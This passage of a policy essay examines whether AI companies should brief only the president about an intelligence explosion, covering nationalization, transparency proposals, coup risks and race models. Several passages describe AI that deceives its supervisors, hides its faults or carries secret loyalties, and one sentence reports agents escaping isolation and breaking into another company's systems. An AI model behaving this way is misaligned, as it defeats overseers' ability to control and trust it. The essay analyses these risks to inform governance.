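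People with quite different politics agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to block a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. He objects that a president can use this power in secret and without clear authority from Congress, perhaps to hold back one company while approving a competitor in which the president's family has invested. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

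Earlier in the summer, Just Security published an argument that courts would quickly block any compulsory permit system that Congress had not authorised. They would probably still block one that the government imposed openly. But an informal system is harder to stop in court, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge, and Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the usual rules for suing a federal agency.

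Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, is suing for information about the administration's unpublished voluntary framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Conner lists basic questions that were still unanswered in October, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. A company thinking of warning America's allies as well as the president would need to know the answer to the second question.

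Most of this system depends on a company wanting to release its model. If a company kept its best AI for its own research, officials would have no launch to delay, and the June order's tests measure hacking ability, not the ability to do AI research. But the export letter covered access by Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar letter could disrupt an intelligence explosion inside a company even if no customer had used the model.

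### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay called *Situational Awareness*. He thought it absurd to expect the American government to let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence by itself. He predicted that people in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking by 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed an AI version of the Manhattan Project, and that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He imagined something closer to defence contracting than to outright confiscation of the companies. AI labs and cloud computing firms would join a project that the security services in effect controlled, and the core researchers would move to a secure site.

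Aschenbrenner was roughly right about when Washington would take an interest. By the end of 2026 the Pentagon had threatened to use a wartime production law against an AI company, and the head of a spy agency had the job of deciding which models were dangerous. But there was no joint project. The companies still competed with one another and ran their own research, and in September Trump praised them for policing themselves. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of building models, but it has mostly tried to control who uses finished ones. His deadline has not passed, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

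Some politicians have called for public ownership, though usually for economic reasons. On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which he described as a "partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed something similar days earlier. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the security expert Bruce Schneier explains that a public fund would hold half of each company's stock, with voting shares and equal representation on the board, so that the public would share the profits and could block harmful decisions. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders disagreed with the senator's plan, but they later argued for nationalization if investors lose faith in the companies. Their *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) says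 that both companies began with promises to put humanity first and ended up protecting investors.

The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that the government should regulate companies rather than own them. This objection matters more during an intelligence explosion, because a government with half the shares in the leading company would make money if that company raced ahead, but would also have to decide whether to order it to slow down.

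### Would nationalization make AI less safe?

Long before these events, Patel suggested that people worried about AI might come to regret supporting nationalization. He expected that if a company frightened the president and the security agencies took over, the agencies would care more about beating China than about whether researchers could still read an AI's chain of thought, and the employees who cared most about safety would lose influence. He thought China would also be more likely to race if it saw the American government racing.

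Events in 2026 only partly support him. The Pentagon did push Anthropic to drop restrictions it considered important, but these concerned how people use AI, so the dispute is weak evidence of whether officials would neglect the danger of an AI acting on its own. In June, by contrast, the government stopped a leading American model over a security problem. RANE, a risk consultancy, warned that such restrictions could hand Chinese companies a victory. Security officials evidently don't always choose speed. But they tend to choose secrecy and tight control, which could drive out safety researchers as effectively as a race would. The June letter shut out foreign employees regardless of what they worked on.

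Patel distrusted drastic measures, including nationalization, which would be an especially bad mistake if the government could not reverse it. The US government took over the railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in 1920. But it kept a near-monopoly on nuclear technology for much longer, and private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. Officials would probably treat superintelligent AI more like nuclear technology than the railways, because they would see it as a source of military power and would have secrets to protect.

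Scott Alexander told Patel that he expected superintelligence within a few years, so he could look at the actual people in charge. If it were due in 2040, he would fall back on his general views about government and private industry. An autocratic spy agency and an autocratic corporation did not seem very different to him. He thought company leaders had made "slightly better noises" about safety than government leaders had, and joked that he might reconsider if the director of national intelligence turned out to have a popular secret account on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk.

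The companies, or at least Anthropic, probably still did better than the government on that test at the end of 2026, since Amodei had asked for a slower pace and Trump had refused. But leaders change, and the next president or chief executive would inherit whatever powers this one acquired. Alexander's comparison also leaves out that a government can investigate a private company and order it to stop. If the government runs the company itself, that outside check is gone, and courts and Congress have to restrain the executive branch directly.

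Around 2022, Daniel Kokotajlo opposed nationalization for much the same reasons as Patel, because he believed the companies when they talked about slowing down to work on safety. By 2025 he had lost much of that faith and favoured government intervention, though tentatively and without much hope that officials would do the right thing. He still thought secrecy would make both loss of control and concentration of power more likely. His later proposals for openness and a slower pace would use the government's authority without putting officials in charge of a secret project.

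### Could officials run the company?

Even a lawful takeover might fail. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen argued in March 2026 that nationalizing AI would give the lead to competitors. He said that private companies had built the best models and that governments had a poor record with advanced software.

Truman avoided this problem with the steel mills by telling the companies' presidents to keep running them on the government's behalf. A U.S. president could do the same with an AI company but could not force its researchers to stay. Many would have offers elsewhere, and some would leave in protest. If their departures stopped progress, competitors would overtake the government's model within months, since the short commercial life that Ball describes applies to seized models too.

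Cowen's argument from past software projects would be much weaker in an intelligence explosion. Those projects depended on people whom the government could not recruit or manage well, but AI that can do all of the research would make most of the researchers unnecessary. Whoever had the model weights and the data centres would then have most of what the company had, and a small team of loyal engineers might keep the research going.

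AI had not reached that point by late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic still relied on people for much of their research, so a government that seized either company now would need its staff.

The government would need some of the company's staff even after full automation, because somebody has to decide what the AI should work on and notice if it is deceiving its supervisors. The people best able to do this are at the company, and a hostile takeover might drive them away when their judgement mattered most. An administration in a hurry might not see this as a problem, particularly if the AI kept producing impressive results.

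The company's staff lose bargaining power as AI automates their research. If the company warns the president early, he has to negotiate with people he cannot replace. If it waits until the AI can do nearly everything, he may be able to take over with the weights, the data centres and a few cooperative engineers. Employees who want a say in what happens next therefore have good reason to want the warning sent early.

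## Is it enough to tell only the leader?

A company that briefed the president in good time would still leave almost everyone else uninformed. Daniel Kokotajlo expects companies to do this, and he argued against it in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is at least as good as the best people at every mental task. Kokotajlo thought a company could probably build AGI, use it to start an intelligence explosion, and keep both secret for some months. A private briefing would make the secret easier to keep.

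### How a briefing protects the secret

Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new ability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected the gap to grow once AI could do most of the research, because fewer people would need to know.

To work out what a company's leaders would do about the White House, he imagined the worst possible leaders, acting against the interests of all humanity. He reasoned that even they would brief the president, for fear that an employee might tell him first. Once the president had agreed to help keep the technology out of Chinese hands, his first thought about a whistleblower would be "Traitor!" He could help the company tighten its security and discredit anyone who talked.

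American politicians reacted in much this way in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. John Boehner, the Speaker of the House, called him a traitor. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the leak an act of treason. Both already knew about the programme. The episode fits Kokotajlo's prediction well, though they had other reasons to be angry, since Snowden had also taken many other secrets and left the country.

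With the president's help, the company could leave checking the AI to a few dozen people. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. They might have to decide, for example, whether to spend a lot of time and money on a redesign that would make the AI's thoughts easier to monitor but the AI less powerful. They might also have to decide whom the AI should obey if the company and the government disagreed. The White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them might leak.

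Kokotajlo compares this with the physicists who worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations and concluded that it was safe. He expects AI researchers to have similar arguments with fewer calculations and more speculation. He thinks the group will most likely end up trusting an AI that it shouldn't. Some faults are easy to see and fix, but others would make the AI try to hide them. Once AI is more capable than its supervisors and has wide access to their systems, one such fault could be catastrophic.

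More reviewers would have less reason to overlook a fault, though they might still miss a well-hidden one. The people who approved the AI will want to believe they haven't been taking huge risks, and in a closed project they also judge the evidence.

### How a small group could use AI to take power

An AI that did exactly as it was told would still leave a handful of people with enormous power, which Kokotajlo thinks even well-meaning people might abuse. For instance, if they had made reckless decisions, they might fear being put on trial once they gave up control, and ask their AI how to avoid that.

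Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought. They note that even dictators depend on other people. A coup needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will keep working, and these people can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this protection.

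A head of state could do this openly, by giving government and military jobs to AI systems that obey only him. Of the methods in the report, this one suits a president best, because he commands the armed forces and could present each step as modernisation. But it would be slow. Besides software, an army needs drones, robots and vehicles, and factories would struggle to build enough of them during a seventeen-month intelligence explosion.

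Someone who trains the AI could instead give it a secret loyalty. The AI would pass its security tests, be deployed across the government or the army, and later act for whoever it was loyal to. If AI systems were designing their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. A president couldn't arrange this alone, because he doesn't train models. He would need help from a few people inside the company, and he would meet them through a secret partnership.

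The quickest method is to use exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, persuasion, political strategy or weapons design while opponents have only weaker systems. This requires neither robots nor tampering. An intelligence explosion would make the problem worse, because a lead of a few months would become a large difference in ability. A briefed president could start using such a system at once, and his opponents might not know it existed.

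Before the briefing, the president has the army, the police and legal authority, but the company has the AI. A secret agreement between them would give the same few people control of all of these. It could also make loss of control of the AI more likely, because people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with a great deal.

Davidson and colleagues propose that companies write a ban on helping with coups into the rules for their AI, and let several independent groups test whether the ban works. Companies would also audit models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with more than one institution. Governments would build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, buy military AI from several suppliers, and make sure no single person directed enough of it to stage a coup. They would avoid merging AI projects into one unless other dangers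 made it necessary. A company could adopt the ban without telling anyone about an intelligence explosion, but independent groups can audit a model only if they know it exists.

One reader who replied to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* thought that openness would not help either, because power would belong to whoever chose the AI's goals. If the developers told the president the truth, he would take that choice from them by force or manipulation. If they told the public, the government would take over anyway, or an improvised vote would produce a nearly random result, because nobody would know how to combine the wishes of all humanity reliably.

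The first half of that reply is a good reason to tell more people than the president. The standard for public disclosure in the second half is too high. To stop a president from using a company's AI to spy on his opponents, judges and legislators have to find out that he is doing it and act before he is too strong to restrain. They don't have to discover what humanity wants. They are much less certain to act in time than to find out, given how long the courts took over Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

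### What Kokotajlo wants companies to publish

Kokotajlo once thought openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind partly because he came to believe companies would race about as hard as they could whatever anyone announced. That reason would weaken if companies agreed to slow down, since an alarming announcement might then tempt one of them to break the agreement. His other reasons don't depend on the race. He used to think good people should build AI first to stop bad people from using it to seize power, but now he doubts that good people would resist the temptation to seize power themselves. He had also assumed that openness meant giving away the model weights, and later saw that a company could tell the public a lot without doing that.

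He first proposes that chief executives state publicly that a secret intelligence explosion would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to attempt one. Companies would then commit to publishing enough information that breaking this promise would be hard to hide, or governments would require them to. Once its AI reached certain benchmark scores, a company would publish its best internal results on every ability of interest. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to the models it was using internally. It would also publish a safety case, keep it up to date, and let employees criticise it online without asking permission.

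Kokotajlo also recommends the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which he wrote with the policy analyst Dean Ball. Both men discuss the four requirements they propose in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The central demand, as Kokotajlo put it more simply in his interview with Patel, is that a company with an automated army of AI researchers should tell everyone that it is really working and show them some demonstrations.

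Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions. He expects them to decide better if ten to a thousand times as many people are studying the models and the safety case. He also expects them to find it harder to seize power if the rest of society knows what is happening. He says he is more confident in the argument against secrecy than in any particular set of policies.

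### Panic, rivals and documents written for show

Companies and officials may fear that the news would cause panic. Sociologists who study disasters have found that people warned of physical danger seldom panic, and that officials often delay warnings because they wrongly expect panic. Investors may panic more easily. The autumn of 2026 partially tested how people react to such news. Dario Amodei wrote in September that AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and METR supported much of this in November. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's report had led many people to expect faster progress. Governments did not panic, and responded to the autumn's warnings with declarations and a voluntary accord.

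Perhaps most people didn't believe it. Another reply to Kokotajlo's essay suggested that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is going on, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. If that is right, a formal announcement would surprise voters more than markets. One commenter guessed there was only a 2–20% chance that public relations, legal and economic questions would make public pressure bad for safety spending on balance.

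A more serious objection is that publishing would help domestic competitors. A commenter argued that Kokotajlo's measures would show other American companies which research to pursue and help them raise money. Competitors could also train their own models on the outputs of the leading company's model, which is called distillation. Others answered that the effect would depend on whether every company had to publish. A careful company that published alone would help its more reckless rivals and learn nothing from them, but a general rule would require those rivals to publish too.

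How much a company gives away also depends on what it publishes. Competitors can learn from a test score that something is possible, but little about how to do it. They can learn more from access to the model, and most from details of the research. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence because it feared helping rivals. A company can therefore publish its scores and an evaluator's conclusions without helping rivals much. Publishing the reasons behind those conclusions would help them more, but the company could still show the reasons to evaluators and officials.

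Scott Alexander's worry that companies would publish safety documents written for show has some support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which was weak evidence because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. Anyone could read that criticism because Anthropic had published its reasoning, which is roughly how Kokotajlo hopes safety cases will work.

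The next report, in August, had a subtler problem. The public version sounded more certain than the private one that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. Outside readers could not have noticed the difference, but METR had both versions, and Brinsa reports METR's view that describing the speedup as "roughly two" would have been more informative. A published safety case is much more useful if someone independent has also read the unpublished version.

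### Congress, courts, allies and evaluators

A company worried about making the warning public could tell a few more people in confidence. Congressional leaders are the obvious choice, since Congress controls federal spending and can pass laws. American presidents can already limit their reports on the most sensitive covert operations to just eight of them.

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because leaders who were supposed to supervise it helped conceal it. Kokotajlo notes that officials hid the project from Congress, partly for fear that Congress would cut off its funds. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, did brief the Speaker of the House and two colleagues, who agreed to get the money approved without telling other members what it was for. Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, had already dropped an inquiry into one of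 the project's plants at Stimson's request. He learned what the plant was for only after he became president.

Confidential briefings can also leave legislators unable to judge what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a secret briefing on the government's warrantless wiretapping. He wrote to the vice president that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he could not evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff. The programme continued. A senator would find it even harder to assess an intelligence explosion under the same rules.

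Briefing leaders of both parties, and letting them bring technical staff, would help. The Constitution also protects legislators, unlike employees, from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the public record. Kokotajlo told Patel that Congress should ideally also have substantial power over the "spec", the document that sets out how an AI should behave. Companies would publish the spec, and an independent body would check whatever they held back.

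A company can't simply brief a federal court, because courts decide disputes between parties. If the facts are secret, the people affected may not even be able to sue. Early in 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Since 2006 a special court had been approving the bulk collection of phone records in secret hearings where normally only the government argued. In 2015, two years after Snowden's leak, an ordinary appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the collection, and Congress then ended it. Some members of Congress and some judges had known about the collection for years, but they acted differently once everyone else knew.

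**Allied governments** have their own experts and intelligence services, and a US president can't fire their leaders. They would also be less likely to treat an American whistleblower as a traitor. But they have little power over an American company. The Netherlands, for example, could refuse to export more of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only a Dutch company makes, but that would hardly affect data centres already running.

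Even a formal veto may not last if an ally holds it in secret. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the atomic bomb without the other's consent. Congress did not know about the agreement, and in 1946 it passed a law that cut Britain off from most American nuclear information. Britain gave up its veto less than two years later. A company that warned the British government but not Congress could leave Britain with a similarly fragile arrangement.

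Independent evaluators are better placed to understand the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, which used the equivalent of only two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR could disclose any redactions, say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and list important evidence that it couldn't discuss. An evaluator with these rights, which the congressional leaders of 1944 lacked, can keep a company's technical secrets without hiding that they exist.

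The work is still awkward. In a July 2026 post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher described how METR had produced an earlier report on several AI companies. METR had to justify every question in advance by showing how it related to the risk of AI acting against its developers, so it couldn't just ask the companies to describe how they trained their models. Lawyers and communications staff went over the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence, and when they were free to talk to others, they heard many points they hadn't considered. In a separate exercise, one employee spent three weeks hiding from his own manager how the work was going.

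An evaluator that works like this has the same weakness that Kokotajlo saw in a secret project, because very few people get to argue about the evidence. It also can't stop anything. Congress can, but it usually lacks the understanding, so a company that wanted a real check on itself and the president would do better to tell both the evaluator and Congress, and let them talk to each other.

### How much companies already publish

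By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing far more about their use of AI in research than Kokotajlo had expected from companies left to themselves. The table compares what they published with what he asked for.

| Kokotajlo's request in 2025 | The position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A promise not to run an intelligence explosion in secret | OpenAI wrote that the public needs to understand how AI drives research inside the companies, and Amodei announced that AI was speeding up its own development; neither statement is a promise to announce an explosion |
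| Public scores for the best internal models | Both companies have published some results for unreleased models |
| Internal models open to at least 10,000 outside researchers | A few evaluators have had deep access |
| A safety case that anyone can criticise | Anthropic publishes risk reports with redactions, and METR has reviewed parts of them |
| Employees free to criticise the safety case without approval | Many employees signed a petition on slowing AI, but the published figures do not settle what they may say about their own company |

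Anthropic and OpenAI have gone furthest in disclosing their models' scores. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's record on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to write code or solve science problems. It responds to similar figures from OpenAI. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above the company's best public model on a combined measure of ability. Anthropic revealed that model's score within about five weeks, much sooner than Kokotajlo's three to nine months, but it took more than three months to reveal the August model's.

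These disclosures do much of what Kokotajlo wanted from the first part of his plan. Attentive outsiders can now tell that AI research is accelerating and that the companies have better models than they sell. But outsiders can't test those models or read most of the evidence about whether they are safe. They also learn little from the figures about who gives the AI its instructions. If a company had quietly agreed to help the president against his opponents, its share of automated research and its benchmark scores would look the same.

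Anthropic has begun to fill part of this gap. Besides automation, it reports how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The outside evaluators it has promised will also verify its safety practices and report incidents, and they might notice if somebody were using a model for politics. Kokotajlo now wants the full openness about research that Plan A describes. The METR researcher would welcome that too but expects to settle for audits, because full openness would destroy the companies' very valuable trade secrets and give up much of America's lead over China.

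## Can it be kept secret, and would telling speed up rivals?

Many people who worried about AI used to hope that the most careful developer would work quietly to keep its lead. With a year's lead rather than a week's, it could stop for months to test its systems and still finish first. Kokotajlo once accepted this argument but later abandoned it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* extends the argument to spying. If a long lead makes development safer, spies make everyone less safe by shortening it, so people who care only about safety should oppose espionage even if they don't mind who wins.

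The argument for silence works only if the developer uses its lead to work on safety and silence protects that lead. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model suggests that a company will sometimes use its lead this way, though Anthropic announced the delay publicly. It is doubtful that silence protects the lead, because rivals may learn the secret anyway and knowing it may not make them more dangerous.

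### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race as a mathematical game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster.

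Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

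Suppose two bitter enemies, with *e* at 1 and *µ* at 2, have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3. If each knows only its own capability, its equilibrium safety level is half that capability. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, outscores its rival 0.75 to 0.65, and has a 25% chance of causing a disaster. If each can also see the other's capability, the trailing team drops all its precautions and scores 1.3, because it is close enough to win and has nothing to lose. The leader can match that score only by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

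Knowing each other's capability can also reduce the risk. If the trailing team's capability were only 0.4, the leader would see that it could take every precaution and still win, and the risk would fall from 25% to zero. With these settings, knowledge raises the risk whenever the trailing team has more than half the leader's capability, which happens half the time. But the harm in close races is larger than the benefit in lopsided ones, because once the leader is taking every precaution, a bigger lead can't reduce the risk any further. On average, the risk is 33% when the teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know both.

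The formulas in *Racing to the precipice* give these risks of disaster for other settings:

| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

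Total ignorance is safest in every row, but a company that has measured its own acceleration can't go back to it. When enmity is milder and cutting corners gives a large advantage, as in the third row, it is safer for teams to know about each other than to know only about themselves. The last row suggests that the number of competitors can matter much more than what they know. Going from two teams to five adds at least 25 percentage points to the risk, and with five teams it makes almost no difference whether they know about one another.

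An announcement by one company does not match any of these columns, because the company reveals its own position without learning anyone else's. The game also leaves out theft and imitation, so in it, knowing a rival's capability never makes a team more capable.

### When luck matters

In that game the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is what they call decisiveness. If *m* is 0, each state is equally likely to win. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

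Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on how much luck affects the race. With enmity at 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous only if *m* is above about 6. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and a state with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95%. In less decisive races, cutting corners improves a state's chances so little that states facing a close rival are less tempted to do it. When knowledge is public, states that are far behind also know it, so they stop taking risks to win a race they will probably lose.

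An intelligence explosion could make a small lead decisive. If a company three months ahead reached ten times the normal pace, it would make two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress before its rival reached that pace. But nobody knows whether the acceleration will continue, and a rival might find a better method. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect leads to become more decisive as researchers grow surer of what will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 governments were much more certain, and they hurried. If AI follows the same pattern, a company that warns leaders while the outcome is still in doubt is less likely to set off a reckless race than one that waits until it is sure.

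Some of the other results are less encouraging. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the eventual loser run dangerous tests, which fits AI better because several companies operate powerful agents at once. Each side then takes fewer precautions, because it gets less of the benefit of its own care. Racing an autocracy that worries less about disasters also leads a democracy to cut more corners than racing another democracy would.

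A large lead may not deter a hostile rival either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a trailing state leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work in which a wider gap makes the race safer when hostility is low and more dangerous when it is high. An American president who hoped to discourage China by revealing a large lead would need to know which of these conditions held.

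The historical examples only illustrate the theory, and some fit it better than others. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and America built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that America might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved it was as capable as it boasted. That is hard to believe, given how America reacted when the Soviet Union proved it could launch a satellite. Revealing that it had only four missiles would probably have calmed American leaders much more.

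### Who knew about the atomic bomb

In these models, a team can keep its capability secret if it wants to. The Manhattan Project tried very hard to stay secret, with mixed results. It stayed hidden from Germany and Japan, whose spies never got inside, according to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. It also stayed hidden from nearly all of Congress and from Vice President Truman, who learned of it only after Roosevelt died in April 1945, according to the department's *Harry S. Truman*.

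Soviet intelligence heard of British and American plans for a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up its part of the project and roughly three and a half years before Truman learned of it. The secrecy itself alerted Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist. He noticed that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him.

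The Soviet Union later got much more than a warning. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all passed on secrets from the Los Alamos laboratory, and none of them knew the other two were spying. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was almost identical to the one America had tested four years earlier. The Department of Energy estimates that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

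Most of these spies volunteered because of their beliefs. Hall told his Soviet contact that he wanted to protect the Soviet Union from blackmail at a future peace conference. An AI researcher who feared that one government or company was about to dominate the world could reason similarly, and secrecy would make that fear more plausible.

The Manhattan Project had leaks despite its efforts to maintain secrecy. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that security staff investigated more than 1,500 leaks, mostly loose talk, along with about 100 suspected cases of espionage. As part of the security effort, one agent worked as a hotel clerk for over two years, according to FAS. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* describes how Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, caught one of the seven or eight members of Congress who knew about the project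 talking to a reporter, and appealed to the reporter's patriotism to keep the story out of print.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Manhattan Project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight than about stopping spies. Their secrecy worked better against Americans who could have asked awkward questions than against the Soviet Union, which became America's main rival.

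Smaller projects have stayed secret more successfully. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990. America was suspicious enough to stop selling it nuclear fuel, but Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that South Africa's rivals never knew how far behind they were and so did not race to catch up.

### Could an AI company do better?

A secret intelligence explosion might need fewer people than Los Alamos did. According to *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a few scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. These workers never go home, and the company can read all their messages and erase their memories. AI could also watch the remaining staff for signs of whistleblowing and keep those most likely to leak away from sensitive work. Employees who did speak out would probably need logs or internal documents to convince people, because the public has heard so many exaggerated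 claims about AI.

The essay calls a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely but plausible. The company would still need huge data centres, which satellites can see, and perhaps $10 billion to $100 billion. Investors are reluctant to provide that much without growing sales, but the company could sell weaker models to raise the money. The most questionable assumption is that AI workers keep secrets. OpenAI's agents got out of their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, and a similar escape could reveal the secret.

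Spies are already interested in AI companies' secrets. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. DiMolfetta's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

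An October case bears more directly on private briefings. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a China-aligned group whose members posed as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal logins from experts on AI policy. A president might consult such experts about an intelligence explosion. A company that briefs the White House therefore has to worry about the email accounts of everyone the White House asks for advice, however well the company protects its own computers.

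Chinese companies have relied heavily on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic said in February that Chinese labs had collected 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Lawfare reported. In September three American security agencies described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop, and called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley (2026), *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The White House conceded in a memo on distillation that the copies do not match everything the originals can do (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)).

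Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can use, so a company can prevent it by keeping its best AI internal. This advantage of secrecy grows during an intelligence explosion. If a company released a model every four months while its research ran at ten times the normal pace, each release would contain more than three years of ordinary progress. Rivals who could copy only the released models would fall further behind, and the public would see long quiet periods followed by sudden large advances.

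Withholding a model does not hide its existence for long, though. Anthropic published scores for three unreleased models in December, and a Chinese technology outlet promptly wrote about them. If Anthropic and OpenAI suddenly stopped publishing such figures, someone would probably notice, as Flerov did when American physicists stopped publishing on fission. Analysts might also notice if a company's data centres ran at full power while its customers used only a small part of the computing.

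### The recipe and the news

Soviet scientists had to learn that a bomb was possible before they had much use for a design. Before 1941 the Soviet leadership assumed that nobody could build one in the foreseeable future. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, explain that reports of the British and American effort changed this view and made the Kremlin take its own nuclear physicists more seriously. In September 1942 it told them to resume work on uranium. News of the rival effort was enough to start a programme, but it stayed small until America proved that the bomb worked by destroying Hiroshima. Two weeks later Stalin set up a powerful committee to build one as fast as possible.

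American officials argued about this distinction after the war. Days after Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought only the most technical secrets were worth guarding, and the report left those out. His critics said that a general outline would save the Soviet Union time by showing which methods were worth trying. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian Michael Gordin, who thinks the critics were more right than wrong. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist and a textbook, and even got hints from its omissions about which methods had failed.

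An AI company has similar secrets, but they differ in how easily a rival could use them:

| What the rival gets | How much it helps the rival build AI | Would the bare news reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
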